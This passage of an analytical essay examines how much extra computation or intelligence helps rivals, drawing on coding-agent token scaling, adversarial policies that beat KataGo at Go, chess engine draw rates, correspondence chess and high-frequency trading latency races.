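The straight-line relationship between Elo and the logarithm of computation extends beyond games in which players obstruct each other. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) applies it to single-agent tasks, using simulated two-player games to rate the agents.

For language-model agents, though, the line bends. Liu and colleagues gave four coding systems, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, fourteen open-ended problems with no known best solution, such as making graphics-processor code run faster. Each system could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per session. The researchers then rated each system against itself at different token budgets, which directly measures what extra computation is worth against an otherwise identical rival.

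At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, with all the problems pooled, every system gained less than that. In the ratio form, m started above 1 for the systems that had gained more than 400 points and later fell below 1, so the value of another doubling shrank even between equals. The systems hadn't slowed because they had reached perfect play, since better solutions were still available. On a set of programming-contest problems, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

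Part of the trouble was how the agents used their tokens. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions produced a result 264 points better than one long session. In the toy model, an agent would need 4.6 times as many draws to gain that much. So an agent facing an equal rival may gain more from using its computation better than from getting more of it.

### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman program

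All of these results summarise an agent's capability in one number, but researchers have found a case in Go where a single number is badly misleading.

Go players surround territory with stones, and the player with the higher score wins. In the experiments here, the second player received 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second, so the scores could not be equal. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

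In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the stones.

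The second adversary won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

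### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the adversary had lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence further, along with two others. KataGo's latest network from 2023 had received more than twice as much of the special training, but one new adversary still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another won 91% at 512 visits with a different trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. A further adversary then won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

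The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary, trained after it, used about a quarter as much computation as the defender and won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary that had taken no part in the arms race won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computation, although it did worse when the defender searched more.

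For their third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness. Ring attacks beat the new program too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against itself may never see certain mistakes punished.

Defence may still be possible. Each round of training made KataGo harder to attack, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training would make attacks impractical. Their attackers also had a large advantage, because they could practise without limit against an opponent that had stopped learning. Without such practice, the second adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

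### When one number is not enough

Elo ratings assume that strength is transitive. If A is 100 points ahead of B and B is 200 ahead of C, A must be 300 ahead of C. In any circle of players, the sum of each player's lead over the next must be zero.

A 97.3% score puts the adversary about 620 rating points ahead of KataGo. KataGo is ahead of the best professionals, who are ahead of amateurs, who are ahead of the adversary. Rating differences around a circle must add up to zero, but every lead in this one is positive, so no set of ratings can predict all four results.

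The Hex and knapsack results still hold. Jones checked that his agents met the assumption of transitivity, and Neumann and Gros compared every pairing of their knapsack networks with the formula's predictions and found a close match. But these agents had similar designs and had all learned in the same way, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent, as a real rival might.

This changes two premises of the argument from rivalry. First, parity has to be judged for each pair of agents, because two programs with the same rating against everybody else might be badly mismatched against each other. Second, the outcome no longer depends on which agent is more capable in general, so general improvement may be a poor way to win.

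Extra search can bring a poor return, as it did for KataGo against the ring attack. Going from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, raised KataGo's share of wins from 2.7% to 28%. That is about 40 Elo points per doubling, or m = 0.34, though 50 games give only a rough estimate. A small number of training games on the right positions then stopped the same adversary almost completely. The adversary itself did best at 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing from searching further.

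Both sides still had plenty to gain from improving, since each new attack won games until KataGo had a defense, and each defense worked until the next attack. But the gains came mainly from learning about one opponent, and the adversary that learned the most about KataGo remained a poor Go player. A rival can therefore keep an agent learning without giving it much reason to become more generally intelligent.

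Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about whether an agent should repair a fault that nobody is exploiting, and the results also bear on that question. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these faults before they did. Until then, leaving the faults alone had done KataGo almost no harm, as Bostrom's reasoning suggests. But Omohundro's remedy is for a system to inspect itself and remove its weaknesses before anybody finds them, and this proved much harder than he expected, even when KataGo's defenders knew what kind of attack to look for.

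## Chess engines: when evenly matched players draw

In chess, a player who can't win can often draw, and most games between the strongest programs now end in draws. This is the basis of the stalemate objection to the argument from rivalry. If two agents are both good enough never to lose to each other, more intelligence is worth nothing to either of them, as with perfect players of noughts and crosses.

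Chess engines are programs that search ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach. They are a good way to test the objection because people have measured how much extra thinking time helps engines of very different strengths.

### What twice the time was worth in 2021

In October 2021, Ed Schröder published a study of 35,750 games on the website of his chess program, Rebel. He had each of eleven engines play a copy of itself that had twice as much time per move, at four speeds ranging from one second against two to eight seconds against sixteen. The table shows the gains for five of the engines, each divided by 120.4 to convert it to m.

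| Engine | Rating | Gain, 1 vs 2 seconds | Gain, 8 vs 16 seconds | Draws, 8 vs 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zevra 2.4 | about 2600 | 101 (m = 0.84) | 85 (m = 0.71) | 53.2% |
| Fruit 2.1 | about 2700 | 121 (m = 1.00) | 112 (m = 0.93) | 44.0% |
| Clover 2.4 | about 3200 | 112 (m = 0.93) | 64 (m = 0.53) | 68.6% |
| Stockfish 11 | about 3500 | 88 (m = 0.73) | 54 (m = 0.45) | 75.6% |
| Stockfish 14 | about 3700 | 38 (m = 0.32) | 24 (m = 0.20) | 89.2% |

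The gain from doubling the time shrinks as engines get stronger, and for most engines it also shrinks as they get more time. The earlier spending formula implies that two copies of Fruit would each spend up to about a quarter of the prize's value, while two copies of Stockfish 14 at the slowest speed would each spend only 5%.

The individual figures are rough. Stockfish 14 gained 15 points when its time doubled from four seconds to eight and 24 points when it doubled again to sixteen, but the difference between those gains is probably chance. The sixteen-second copy played 1,000 games in all, against four opponents. If it played each opponent equally often, each result has a margin of error of about 14 points.

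Schröder recalled that in the 1990s some people expected every game to end in a draw once engines searched 14 plies (half-moves) ahead. By 2021, Stockfish 14 searched more than 28 plies on average with a single processor core, and it still lost games to a copy with more time. He concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement.

Draws account for most of the decline. At eight seconds against sixteen, the copy of Stockfish 14 with more time scored 53.4%, and 89.2% of the games were draws, so it must have won 8.8% of the games and lost 2.0%. At one second against two, the copy of Zevra with more time won 40.8% and lost 11.8%. The copy with more time therefore won 4.4 games for each loss with Stockfish and 3.5 with Zevra. In decisive games, doubling the time helped Stockfish, the stronger engine, at least as much as it helped Zevra. But only about one Stockfish game in nine had a winner,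 compared with about half of the Zevra games.

If d is the share of games that end in draws and s is a player's share of the remaining wins, then

expected score = 1/2 + (1 − d)(s − 1/2)

For Stockfish this is 0.5 + 0.108 × 0.315, or 53.4%. As d approaches 1, the score approaches one half, however large s is.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the prize after a draw. Chess gives each player half a point. If the two copies of Stockfish instead kept playing until one of them won, they would need about nine games on average, and the copy with twice the time would take the prize in about 81% of cases, compared with 70–74% for the player with twice the computation in Hex. In a match of 100 games, the copy with more time would finish ahead about 98% of the time. So a high draw rate does little to protect the weaker side if the rivals can keep playing, unless every game is drawn.

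### More cores and newer engines

Later figures for extra computation are lower still. The best engines now gain only 3 to 5 Elo points from doubling their processor cores, according to *Top programs get today 3-5 elo from core doubling* (Uski, 2025), a December 2025 post on the computer chess forum TalkChess. That gain puts m between 0.02 and 0.04. An engine that doubled its cores against an equal opponent would raise its expected score from 50% to at most 50.7%. Uski asked whether a gain of zero would mean that chess was solved.

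Cores are a slightly unfair measure because cores searching at once partly repeat each other's work. In tests from before Stockfish adopted neural networks, its developers found that eight threads (parallel searches) added 179 points and eight times as much time added 218, so cores were 82% as effective as time in that comparison. In Uski's own test, reported in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me* (Jouni, 2024), a single core with three minutes scored 55.75% against three cores with one minute, though over only 200 games.

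This inefficiency is too small to explain the decline. In the older tests, the same eight threads added about 60 points per doubling, many times what Uski reports. The discussion *SMP SF Formula*, started by Bicknell (2021), includes a September 2021 test in which going from one core to sixteen added 33 points to Stockfish, 22 of them from the second core. Between 93% and 97.5% of each version's games were draws.

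Even a very strong engine gains a lot from extra time when it has very little. Stockfish's developers ran a tournament at five seconds per game, plus a twentieth of a second per move, and gave some copies 20% more time. Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from the extra time, and Stockfish 15, which is about 660 points stronger, gained 25. If the gain held at the same rate over a full doubling, m would be about 1.2 for Stockfish 7 and 0.8 for Stockfish 15. Diminishing returns in chess set in when an engine is strong and has enough time to use its strength.

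### How the weaker side holds the draw

Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. Every position has a true result, which is how the game would end if neither side made another mistake. In a drawn position, some moves lose, but often many others keep the draw. The opponent can set problems, but only a player's own mistake can turn a drawn position into a lost one.

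Premise 3 of the argument from rivalry, that the outcome depends on relative capability, therefore fails once the weaker player can reliably find moves that hold the draw, however much better the opponent is. The weaker player doesn't need to find the best move or understand why it is best.

Jef Kaan, a contributor to Uski's discussion, says that in a slightly worse position, which the engine scores at about −0.25, he gives Stockfish more time and White still can't win. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a score of 1.0 on its current scale means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and 0.0 means a draw is almost certain. An engine can therefore play several slightly inferior moves and still be in little danger.

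According to the FAQ, the draw rate between top engines of similar strength approaches 100% from balanced openings, especially in longer games on powerful hardware. In its example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, the winner clearly played better but scored only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points.

Endgame tablebases show how perfect information can lose much of its value. A tablebase lists the true result of every position with few enough pieces, so an engine that consults one can't misjudge those positions. Stockfish's developers tested successive versions with and without tablebases for up to six pieces. The tablebases added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, which usually chose good enough moves without them.

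Economists have added ties to the contest functions described earlier. In *Optimal tie-breaking rules*, Goel and Goyal (2023) consider contests in which a tie becomes more likely as the two sides' efforts get closer. Ties are then most likely when efforts are equal, which is where a small lead would otherwise matter most. Near that point, a little more effort hardly changes the chance of a tie and mainly improves a side's chance of winning if there is no tie, so it gains little when most contests are tied.

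Goel and Goyal also ask who should get the prize after a tie. When one side values the prize more, both sides try harder if ties go to the weaker side. When the rivals are equal, the tie rule doesn't change how hard they try in equilibrium. So although a champion who keeps the title after a draw has a large advantage, in Goel and Goyal's model neither the champion nor an equal challenger has any more reason to improve than if they split the prize.

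### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is close to a contest in which both sides can use as much computation as they want. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines. Most players have powerful computers, databases with millions of games, and tablebases for positions with up to seven pieces.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, describes the effect in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards won an invitational tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. In the world final he had only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. A commenter on the US Chess forum, in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*,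 noted that nobody in the final won or lost more than two games except the player who finished last.

Extra human insight could once win games. In 2017, Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that people and engines had missed because it seemed at first glance to lose a piece. He says such wins became far harder once engines used neural networks to evaluate positions. His remaining hope is slow manoeuvring within a fixed pawn structure, where a plan may be too long for an engine to find.

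Edwards tried this in the final, against Sergey Osipov. He manoeuvred for 37 moves to induce Black to advance one pawn to the square he wanted. He believed he could force it another square forward, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He chose another plan, and the game ended in a draw.

Draws are even more common in more recent events. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* says that in one world championship final the only wins and losses happened because a participant died. Another replied that the preliminary rounds and semifinals still produced decisive games, but a third pointed out that the second contributor's example came from 2017–2020, before Stockfish had a neural network.

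The few remaining wins seem to depend more on accidents than on analysis. If a clerical error decides a world title, a player might gain more from checking each move before sending it than from buying a faster computer.

### Checkers, poker and strategies that no opponent can beat

Chess players suspect that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for checkers in 2007. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Poker has hidden cards and plenty of luck, and one player or the other wins most hands. But two perfect players would break even on average over the long run.

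Both results concern equilibrium strategies. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by switching to another. Let v be the average amount the first player wins when both use such strategies. If the first player keeps to its equilibrium strategy, it wins v on average against the opponent's best reply and at least v against any other. A more intelligent opponent may find the best reply sooner, but it cannot push that average below v. If the players regularly swap seats, v and −v cancel out, so a player that uses an equilibrium strategy in each seat at least breaks even on average.

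In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest example, someone who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, however good that opponent is at psychology. In poker, "essentially solved" means that the strategy is extremely close to an equilibrium. If the best possible reply wins an average of ε per hand against it when both players take each seat equally often, then no opponent, however intelligent, can average more than ε per hand.

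An equilibrium strategy limits losses, but it may not win as much as possible from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who notices the pattern can then win every round. Greater intelligence can therefore still be worth having against opponents who make mistakes, even when it gives no advantage against a rival who has found an equilibrium.

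A high draw rate doesn't prove two programs have reached this point. In Uski's discussion, one contributor says the best checkers programs drew all their games for years, until a breakthrough produced better ones. The contributors also mention a 624-game match with 620 draws, three wins for one side and one for the other. Another contributor, Uri Blass, wondered whether many of the draws contained losing mistakes that the opponent didn't know how to exploit.

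Something similar certainly happened in correspondence chess, where Edwards checked his best old games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Self-play in Go also left KataGo with weaknesses that its copies did not exploit. Two equal rivals may draw because neither makes a losing mistake or because both miss the same mistakes, and greater intelligence could produce a win only in the second case.

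### Openings that favour one side

People who test engines reduce draws by starting each game from a position in which one side, usually White, already has a clear advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. A stronger engine is more likely to win from the better position and to avoid losing from the worse one.

Stockfish's developers compared Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 over 35,840 pairs of games from balanced openings and another 35,840 pairs from unbalanced ones. Each engine had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

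| Openings | Stockfish 17's lead | Pairs it won | Tied pairs | Pairs it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 72 points | 37.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Unbalanced | 164 points | 84.8% | 14.7% | 0.5% |

Both rows use the same two engines and time limits, so the choice of opening alone more than doubled the newer engine's measured advantage.

Extra thinking time also keeps more of its value when games start from unbalanced openings. From balanced openings, quadrupling Stockfish 14's time reduced its deficit by about 26 points per doubling, but doubling the time again recovered only another 12. From unbalanced openings, it recovered 38 points per doubling at first and 42 from the next doubling. On that evidence, m falls from 0.22 to 0.10 in the balanced games and stays a little above 0.3 in the unbalanced ones.

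But unbalanced openings also limit how large a lead can get. In the same discussion as Uski's 2024 test, Andrew Grant, a developer of the engine Torch, reported that Torch gained 87 points when its time rose from one second a move to two, and another 78 when it rose from two to four. Those gains add up to 165 points, but in a direct match between four seconds and one, the lead was only 139. With 32 times as much time, the lead was 190.5.

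John Kominek explained that the pattern occurs because even the copy with one second is good enough to avoid losing when it has the better side of the opening. Its opponent can therefore usually get at most a win and a draw from a pair of games. That is 75% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 190.8 rating points. Stockfish 17's 164-point lead is close to this limit, so the limit probably hid part of what Stockfish 14 gained from its first two doublings of time.

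Two perfect players would tie every pair of games in which they play the same opening once with each color. If the opening position is a win for White, each player wins once, and if it is a draw, both games are drawn. Unbalanced openings therefore delay the point at which stronger play stops improving results, but they don't prevent it.

These openings also work only within a narrow range. If White's advantage is too small, the games end in draws, and if it is too large, White wins both games. Testers can search for openings near the boundary and replace them as engines improve, which a contestant usually can't do. Kaan argues that Black can always stop a stronger engine from steering a normal game into positions complicated enough to cause mistakes. The reply is therefore strongest for conflicts that happen to start near a tipping point, such as a negotiation in which one side is almost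 able to walk away.

### Better programs still win

Another reply to the stalemate objection is that engines keep defeating their predecessors. In the balanced test, Stockfish 14 lost 38% of its pairs against Stockfish 17. In 2021 it had drawn almost nine games in ten against a copy of itself with twice the time, but that was weak evidence that it was nearly perfect. Many of those draws may have depended on neither copy being able to exploit the other's mistakes.

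Improving the engine helped far more than giving it extra time. Stockfish 14 needed roughly six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in games of about ten seconds, and sixteen times as long in games of about a minute. Pohl (2025), who maintains a rating list based on unbalanced openings, found that evaluating positions with a neural network instead of handwritten rules added nearly 300 points to Stockfish. He also found that 30% more time added about 20 points to Torch. If that rate held, each doubling of time would add roughly 53 points, so gaining 300 would take between five and six doublings. An agent that seems to have reached stalemate may no longer benefit from more computation but could still benefit from better methods.

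Stockfish has kept improving since then. Its developers report gains over the previous version of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 each for Stockfish 17 and 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to September 2026. Over the same releases, the new version's ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost fell from as high as 12 to 1 to a little over 3 to 1. These are best-case figures, perhaps from different test conditions, so the decline may not mean much.

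The rating gains also depend partly on the openings. According to a contributor to the Lichess thread, the developers stopped using balanced openings in their regular tests of progress in June 2023, because so few games had a winner that the tests wasted resources. With balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 108 points in the ten-second games and 72 in the one-minute games. When Stockfish 14 had eight times as long, the lead was 7 points, and 92% of the pairs were tied.

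Better methods therefore let one side win again, but less often as both sides get more time. The same Lichess contributor expects today's Stockfish, with three minutes a move on an eight-core machine, to draw most games from the normal starting position even against an engine from 10 or 20 years from now. Nobody can test that forecast yet, and the failed prediction about 14 plies is a reason for caution, but today's correspondence results make the forecast more plausible than it would have been in the 1990s.

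Even when better methods still win games, an engine's owner may prefer to spend its resources elsewhere. Chess.com stopped working to make Torch stronger when it was among the top two or three engines and, according to a forum user, only about 50 points behind Stockfish 17. Grant says the company never meant to climb the rating lists. It wanted a modern engine to build into its products, and he now works on features for human users. Chess.com had a close rival and a measurable gap to close, but a stronger engine would have done little for its business. This case illustrates the stricter form of premise 4, which requires intelligence to be a better use of resources than the alternatives.

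### Contests with other rules

Chess has fixed rules and an almost balanced starting position, and few conflicts outside games have both. A company may start with more customers, or an army with better ground. New weapons and new laws can also make a safe position unsafe. An agent that has learned to avoid defeat under one set of rules might need more intelligence to avoid it under the next.

This reply applies more broadly than pointing to unbalanced openings or better programs, because a changing contest may never stay the same long enough for both sides to master it. But the chess results can't show how often this happens, only that draws become common when the rules stay the same and both sides have time to learn them.

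Correspondence players are now testing a scoring system, designed by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar, that separates draws by the material left on the board. A win scores 5–0, a draw with a material advantage 3–1, and an equal draw 2–2. Nickel organised a 78-game tournament for 13 strong players, starting in November 2025, to find out whether the system can separate tied players and how it changes their play. If it works, a small superiority that earned no extra points under the old rules will earn them again.

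How players respond matters as much as the scoring. Rutar expects White to avoid lifeless openings, since an equal draw becomes a success for Black. But a reader of Nickel's article expects players to stop sacrificing pieces for long-term chances, because being behind in material would now lose them points even in a draw, and expects the share of draws to rise to almost 100%.

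## High-speed trading: a race in which being faster kept paying

In high-speed trading, automated systems compete to have their orders handled first, and unlike two chess engines, they can almost never draw. An exchange's computer handles the orders for each share one at a time, so even when several arrive at the same instant, it has to put one of them first.

### How latency arbitrage works

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. It hurts market makers most. These firms offer to buy and sell at all times, and they earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. For example, a market maker in New York might offer to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 at $100.01, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago.

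1. The futures price jumps, which means the fund's shares are now worth $100.05.
2. The offer at $100.01 is out of date, or "stale".
3. The market maker sends a message to cancel it. At the same moment, other firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If it is an order to buy, the sender gains four cents a share at the market maker's expense. If it is the cancellation, the offer disappears and the buyers get nothing.

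This is latency arbitrage, also known as sniping. All the firms saw the same public price and knew what it meant, so they could compete only on speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) showed that somebody profits even if every firm is equally fast, because the exchange must process one message first. If one of ten equally fast firms is the market maker, it loses the race nine times out of ten. It recovers the loss by charging everyone a wider spread.

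Budish and colleagues studied this pair of prices using the exchanges' data feeds, which record changes to the millisecond. Competition shortened the median arbitrage opportunity from about 97 milliseconds in 2005 to about 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed roughly constant. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

The prize for speed doesn't always hold up this well. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines arbitrage that takes two or more consecutive trades on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, the delay between the first trade and the second fell from a typical 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, and the profit per sequence also fell. In the index trade, the prize depends mainly on how far the news moves the futures price, which the snipers' speed doesn't change. In the crypto trade, competition may have shrunk the price gaps that traders were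 profiting from.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses message data from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Ordinary market data include only the orders that succeed, so they can't be used to tell who lost a race or whether there was one. Britain's financial regulator obtained the messages from the exchange under its legal powers. There are about 2.2 billion of them, covering 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

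The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants went after the same offer, some succeeded and some failed, and their messages were so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have come that close together about four times a day.

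The winner's most common margin over the first loser was 5–10 microseconds (millionths of a second), while the median was 46 and the average was 79. For a typical FTSE 100 share, all the day's races together lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22% of the day's trading volume.

An average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races because the price moved back. Together, races across all UK shares were worth about £60 million a year. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3–8.4 billion. They also estimated that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17%.

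Six firms won 82% of the races, and the same six came second in about 85%. So a small group of near-equal rivals kept beating one another, and almost everyone else was too slow to compete.

The London data are more than ten years old, and newer evidence is less direct. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, found separate transactions only microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation it offers, but the public data leave out failed attempts, so the study can't confirm that races were the cause. But firms are still competing for speed. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *High Frequency Trading Triggers a Showdown Over a London Rooftop* described a fight over radio links on the roof of the London exchange's data centre.

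### Why the return to speed did not run out

Investors gain very little when a price adjusts after 7 milliseconds instead of 97. Faster, more automated trading helped them at first. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. The benefit to the market as a whole then levelled off, as one would expect when a task is nearly solved, but firms kept paying for speed.

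They did so because the profit depends on the order of arrival. A firm that arrives one microsecond ahead gets the same shares at the same price as a firm that arrives a full second ahead, regardless of how quickly the market as a whole reacts.

The London figures suggest that arriving 46 microseconds sooner would have been worth roughly £8 million a year to the second most successful firm. That firm won 18% of FTSE 100 races and was the first loser in another 27%. Half of all races were decided by less than 46 microseconds, so if those losses were typical, the extra speed would have turned about half of them into wins. The firm's share of wins would have risen to around 31%, in races worth £60 million a year in total. In 2005, a typical opportunity in the American index trade lasted 97 milliseconds, more than 2,000 times as long as 46 microseconds.

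The £8 million is a private return, so it lasts only until the other firms catch up. If that took three months, the improvement would have earned about £2 million. This is why *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy speed to avoid being sniped and investors pay for it through the spread.

The race depended on near-equal rivals. In the largest category of race trades, about a third of the volume, one of the four most aggressive firms in the top six traded with somebody outside the top six. A fast firm already wins practically every time against such slow counterparties. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that high-speed traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of trades at stale prices in dark pools (private venues that borrow their prices from public exchanges). Without the other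 five to compete against, a fast firm would have had little reason to become any faster.

It is harder to say whether the spending was worthwhile, because firms don't publish what they pay for speed, so outsiders can't compare the cost of saving a microsecond with what it earns. Firms kept paying, which suggests they expected to profit, or at least to lose less than they would by falling behind.

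### How much a tiny lead is worth

Being faster helps a trader only if the lead is large enough to affect whose message the exchange processes first, and exchanges add small random delays that can reverse that order. In about 4% of the London races, the message that reached the exchange first was processed second.

The difference form of the contest success function describes this well if the input is time. Of two firms, the one with a lead of L wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−L/s)), where s measures the random delay. A lead of 3.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) is practically worthless if s is 10 microseconds, because the chance of winning is 50.008%, but the chance rises to 96% if s is one nanosecond.

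The 3.2 nanoseconds come from a real dispute. Eurex, a derivatives exchange in Frankfurt, has a very predictable network. According to *Insights into trading system dynamics*, a presentation by Eurex's owner, Deutsche Börse, the first bytes of a message reserve its place in the queue for the next switch. This gives firms a reason to start sending an order before they know whether they want it, a practice called speculative triggering. If the news they are waiting for doesn't come, they abandon the order partway through.

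Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that some competitors went much further and sent millions of malformed fragments a second. *The Race Below the Nanosecond*, published by Hoptroff, which sells timing services, summarises a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report on the case. Mosaic says the technique saved about 3.2 nanoseconds and earned the firms using it hundreds of millions of dollars. Eurex denies that corrupted messages were swamping it, as Global Trading reported in *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Mosaic is a party to the dispute, so its profit figure deserves some suspicion, but nanoseconds could matter on a network like this.

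On some blockchains, by contrast, a slightly faster connection often makes no difference. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, explain that on networks such as Arbitrum, which processes transactions in batches before settling them on Ethereum, messages travel over public routes with unpredictable delays. Traders therefore send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one gets through first, and pay a fee for the copies that fail. This is close to the toy model of random draws in the section on Hex, since each copy is another draw.

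### Limits on what speed can do

Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York. By 2011, the typical opportunity in the index trade already lasted less than twice that. Firms can still get faster on some routes. Finance News Network's *High-Frequency Traders Chase Speed of Light* describes a Sydney firm that bounces signals from Chicago off the upper atmosphere because fibre-optic cable is slower. On the best routes, though, all the leading firms will eventually be close to the minimum travel time.

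This limit doesn't end the race immediately, because firms compete over differences in speed, and those can keep shrinking. Light travels just under a metre in 3.2 nanoseconds. But once the differences are smaller than the random delays in the exchange's equipment, luck would decide the winner and more speed would be worth almost nothing, even though the prize and the rivals would remain.

A more serious limit of this case is that speed is only one part of capability. Latency arbitrage is so mechanical that a cleverer analysis of the news would win nothing, and the time spent on it could lose the race. Firms have moved trading programs from software to specialised hardware to save time. Rivalry can therefore push a system to do less thinking per decision while making the engineers who design it more valuable. Aquilina and colleagues call skilled people perhaps the most important input to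 the race.

Judgement matters again when the right trade is less obvious. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested trading agents built on language models in a simulation based on historical prices. The smaller models answered sooner but often missed complicated patterns, and their bad decisions cancelled out the advantage of speed. A slow answer reduced the profit gradually, whereas in a latency race it would have lost all of it, so the test penalised slowness less than a real exchange would.

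### Changing the rules

Budish and colleagues blamed the race on the design of exchanges and proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price.

Suppose a sniper is 46 microseconds faster than the market maker. In a continuous market, leaving random delays aside, the sniper wins every time. With an auction every tenth of a second, both usually have time to react before the deadline, and the market maker cancels its stale offer. The sniper's lead matters only if the news arrives in the 46-microsecond window when the sniper can still make the auction and the market maker can't, which happens about once in 2,200 times. Even then, other snipers may also be in time, and because the auction sets one price for everybody, they have to outbid each other. In the earlier example, this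 would push the price up from $100.01 towards $100.05 and leave them little profit.

The rivals in this example are as evenly matched as before and still want the same money. Only the rule for choosing the winner has changed, and that change has removed nearly all the profit from being slightly faster.

Established stock exchanges have had little reason to adopt batch auctions. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), citing earlier research, attributes this to the money exchanges make by selling speed. For instance, they rent out space for traders' computers next to their own, and batch auctions would make that space less valuable.

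Some exchanges have proposed or introduced speed bumps, or deliberate short delays. Delaying every message equally would leave the order of arrival unchanged, so a speed bump has to hold back the snipers while letting market makers cancel or update their offers. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders mainly to protect offers already on its books. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from several other exchanges but found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do. The effect of speed bumps on spending is hard to measure because trading firms keep their spending secret.

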